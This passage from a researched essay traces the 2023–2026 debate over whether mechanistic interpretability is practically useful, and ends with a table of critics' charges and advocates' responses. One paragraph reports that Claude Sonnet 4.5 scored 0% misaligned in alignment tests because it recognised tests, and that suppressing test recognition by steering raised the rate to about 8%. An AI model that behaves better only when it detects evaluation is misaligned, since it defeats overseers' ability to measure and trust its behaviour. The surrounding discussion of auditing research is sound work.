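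One commenter on *EIS XIII* shared some of Casper's concerns but thought it reasonable for Anthropic to test one kind of robustness first. The commenter pointed out that outsiders could run some of the missing experiments, but not those on a very large model. If Anthropic made no significant progress on robustness within a year, the commenter would be more inclined to agree with Casper.

In January 2025 Casper signed Sharkey and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which appeared in a journal that September. Many of the people whose work he had criticised or tested also signed it, including Nanda, Conmy, Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and Stefan Heimersheim, who had solved Casper's digit challenge. By signing, the advocates accepted that their techniques had not proven consistently useful for engineering, and Casper put his name to a paper meant to guide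 more of this research. A paper with so many signatories is weak evidence of what any one of them would have written alone, though each chose to sign it.

Nanda's own position had moved by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him. Wiblin summarised the change as a shift from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal", with interpretability as one useful tool among many. That December, Nanda explained his team's new direction in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team wrote that it was not claiming ambitious reverse-engineering was useless or should stop. It also said that its new approach was not really mechanistic interpretability but something broader.

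The team's main example of a practical success came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%, which an engineer would want to know before release. However, the tool was simple steering, and autoencoder features did no better. Some of the 8% might also be an effect of the steering, like the false confessions in AuditBench.

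Among advocates, DeepMind's team most clearly accepted both the facts and much of the advice. Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability against Segerie, objected that reasoning from a theory of impact steers people away from important discoveries, and complained that everyone seemed to have "given up". He soon softened the remark and said Nanda's project was not his main target. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from the kind of incremental work Ngo distrusted.

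Some advocates may have changed their minds without saying so publicly. Greenblatt thought the field had quietly dropped its early goal of turning whole models into readable code, and he feared that Anthropic still relied on interpretability more than its progress justified. Shlegeris said that some Anthropic staff shared his frustration with the company's interpretability work and "just don't talk about it". This is hearsay from two sceptics, but employees have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts when their employer promotes the research.

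| Charge | Advocates' position in 2023 | Advocates' position in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picked examples | Partly accepted. Nanda conceded thin testing of the French neuron and pointed to a head tested on ordinary text. | Accepted by Lindsey and colleagues for their own cases. |
| Toy tasks | Not defended by Nanda, who wanted work on real chatbots. | Largely accepted by DeepMind's team, which holds such projects to a higher standard. |
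| Expert labour | No advocate's direct statement found. | Partly accepted. Anthropic's team still finds it unwieldy to study transcripts with autoencoders. |
| No benchmarks | Fact not disputed. Nanda doubted that every project needed a measured goal. | Need accepted by DeepMind's team. Lindsey and colleagues prefer qualitative judgement. |
| Losing to simple baselines | Nanda agreed to try probes first but expected to trust features more. Marks disputed the charge where labelled data is lacking. | Accepted by DeepMind's team for autoencoder probes, and by Marks for monitoring. Marks still expects an advantage where labelled data is lacking. |
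| No practical use | Accepted by Nanda, except for "very far from being useful". | Sharkey and colleagues accept that use has not been consistent. DeepMind's team cites the audit of Sonnet 4.5. |
| Conclusion that researchers should redirect their effort | Acted on by Redwood, though Greenblatt still favoured some funding. Rejected by Ngo in its general form. | Acted on by DeepMind's team. Disputed by Ngo, Gao and Bau. |
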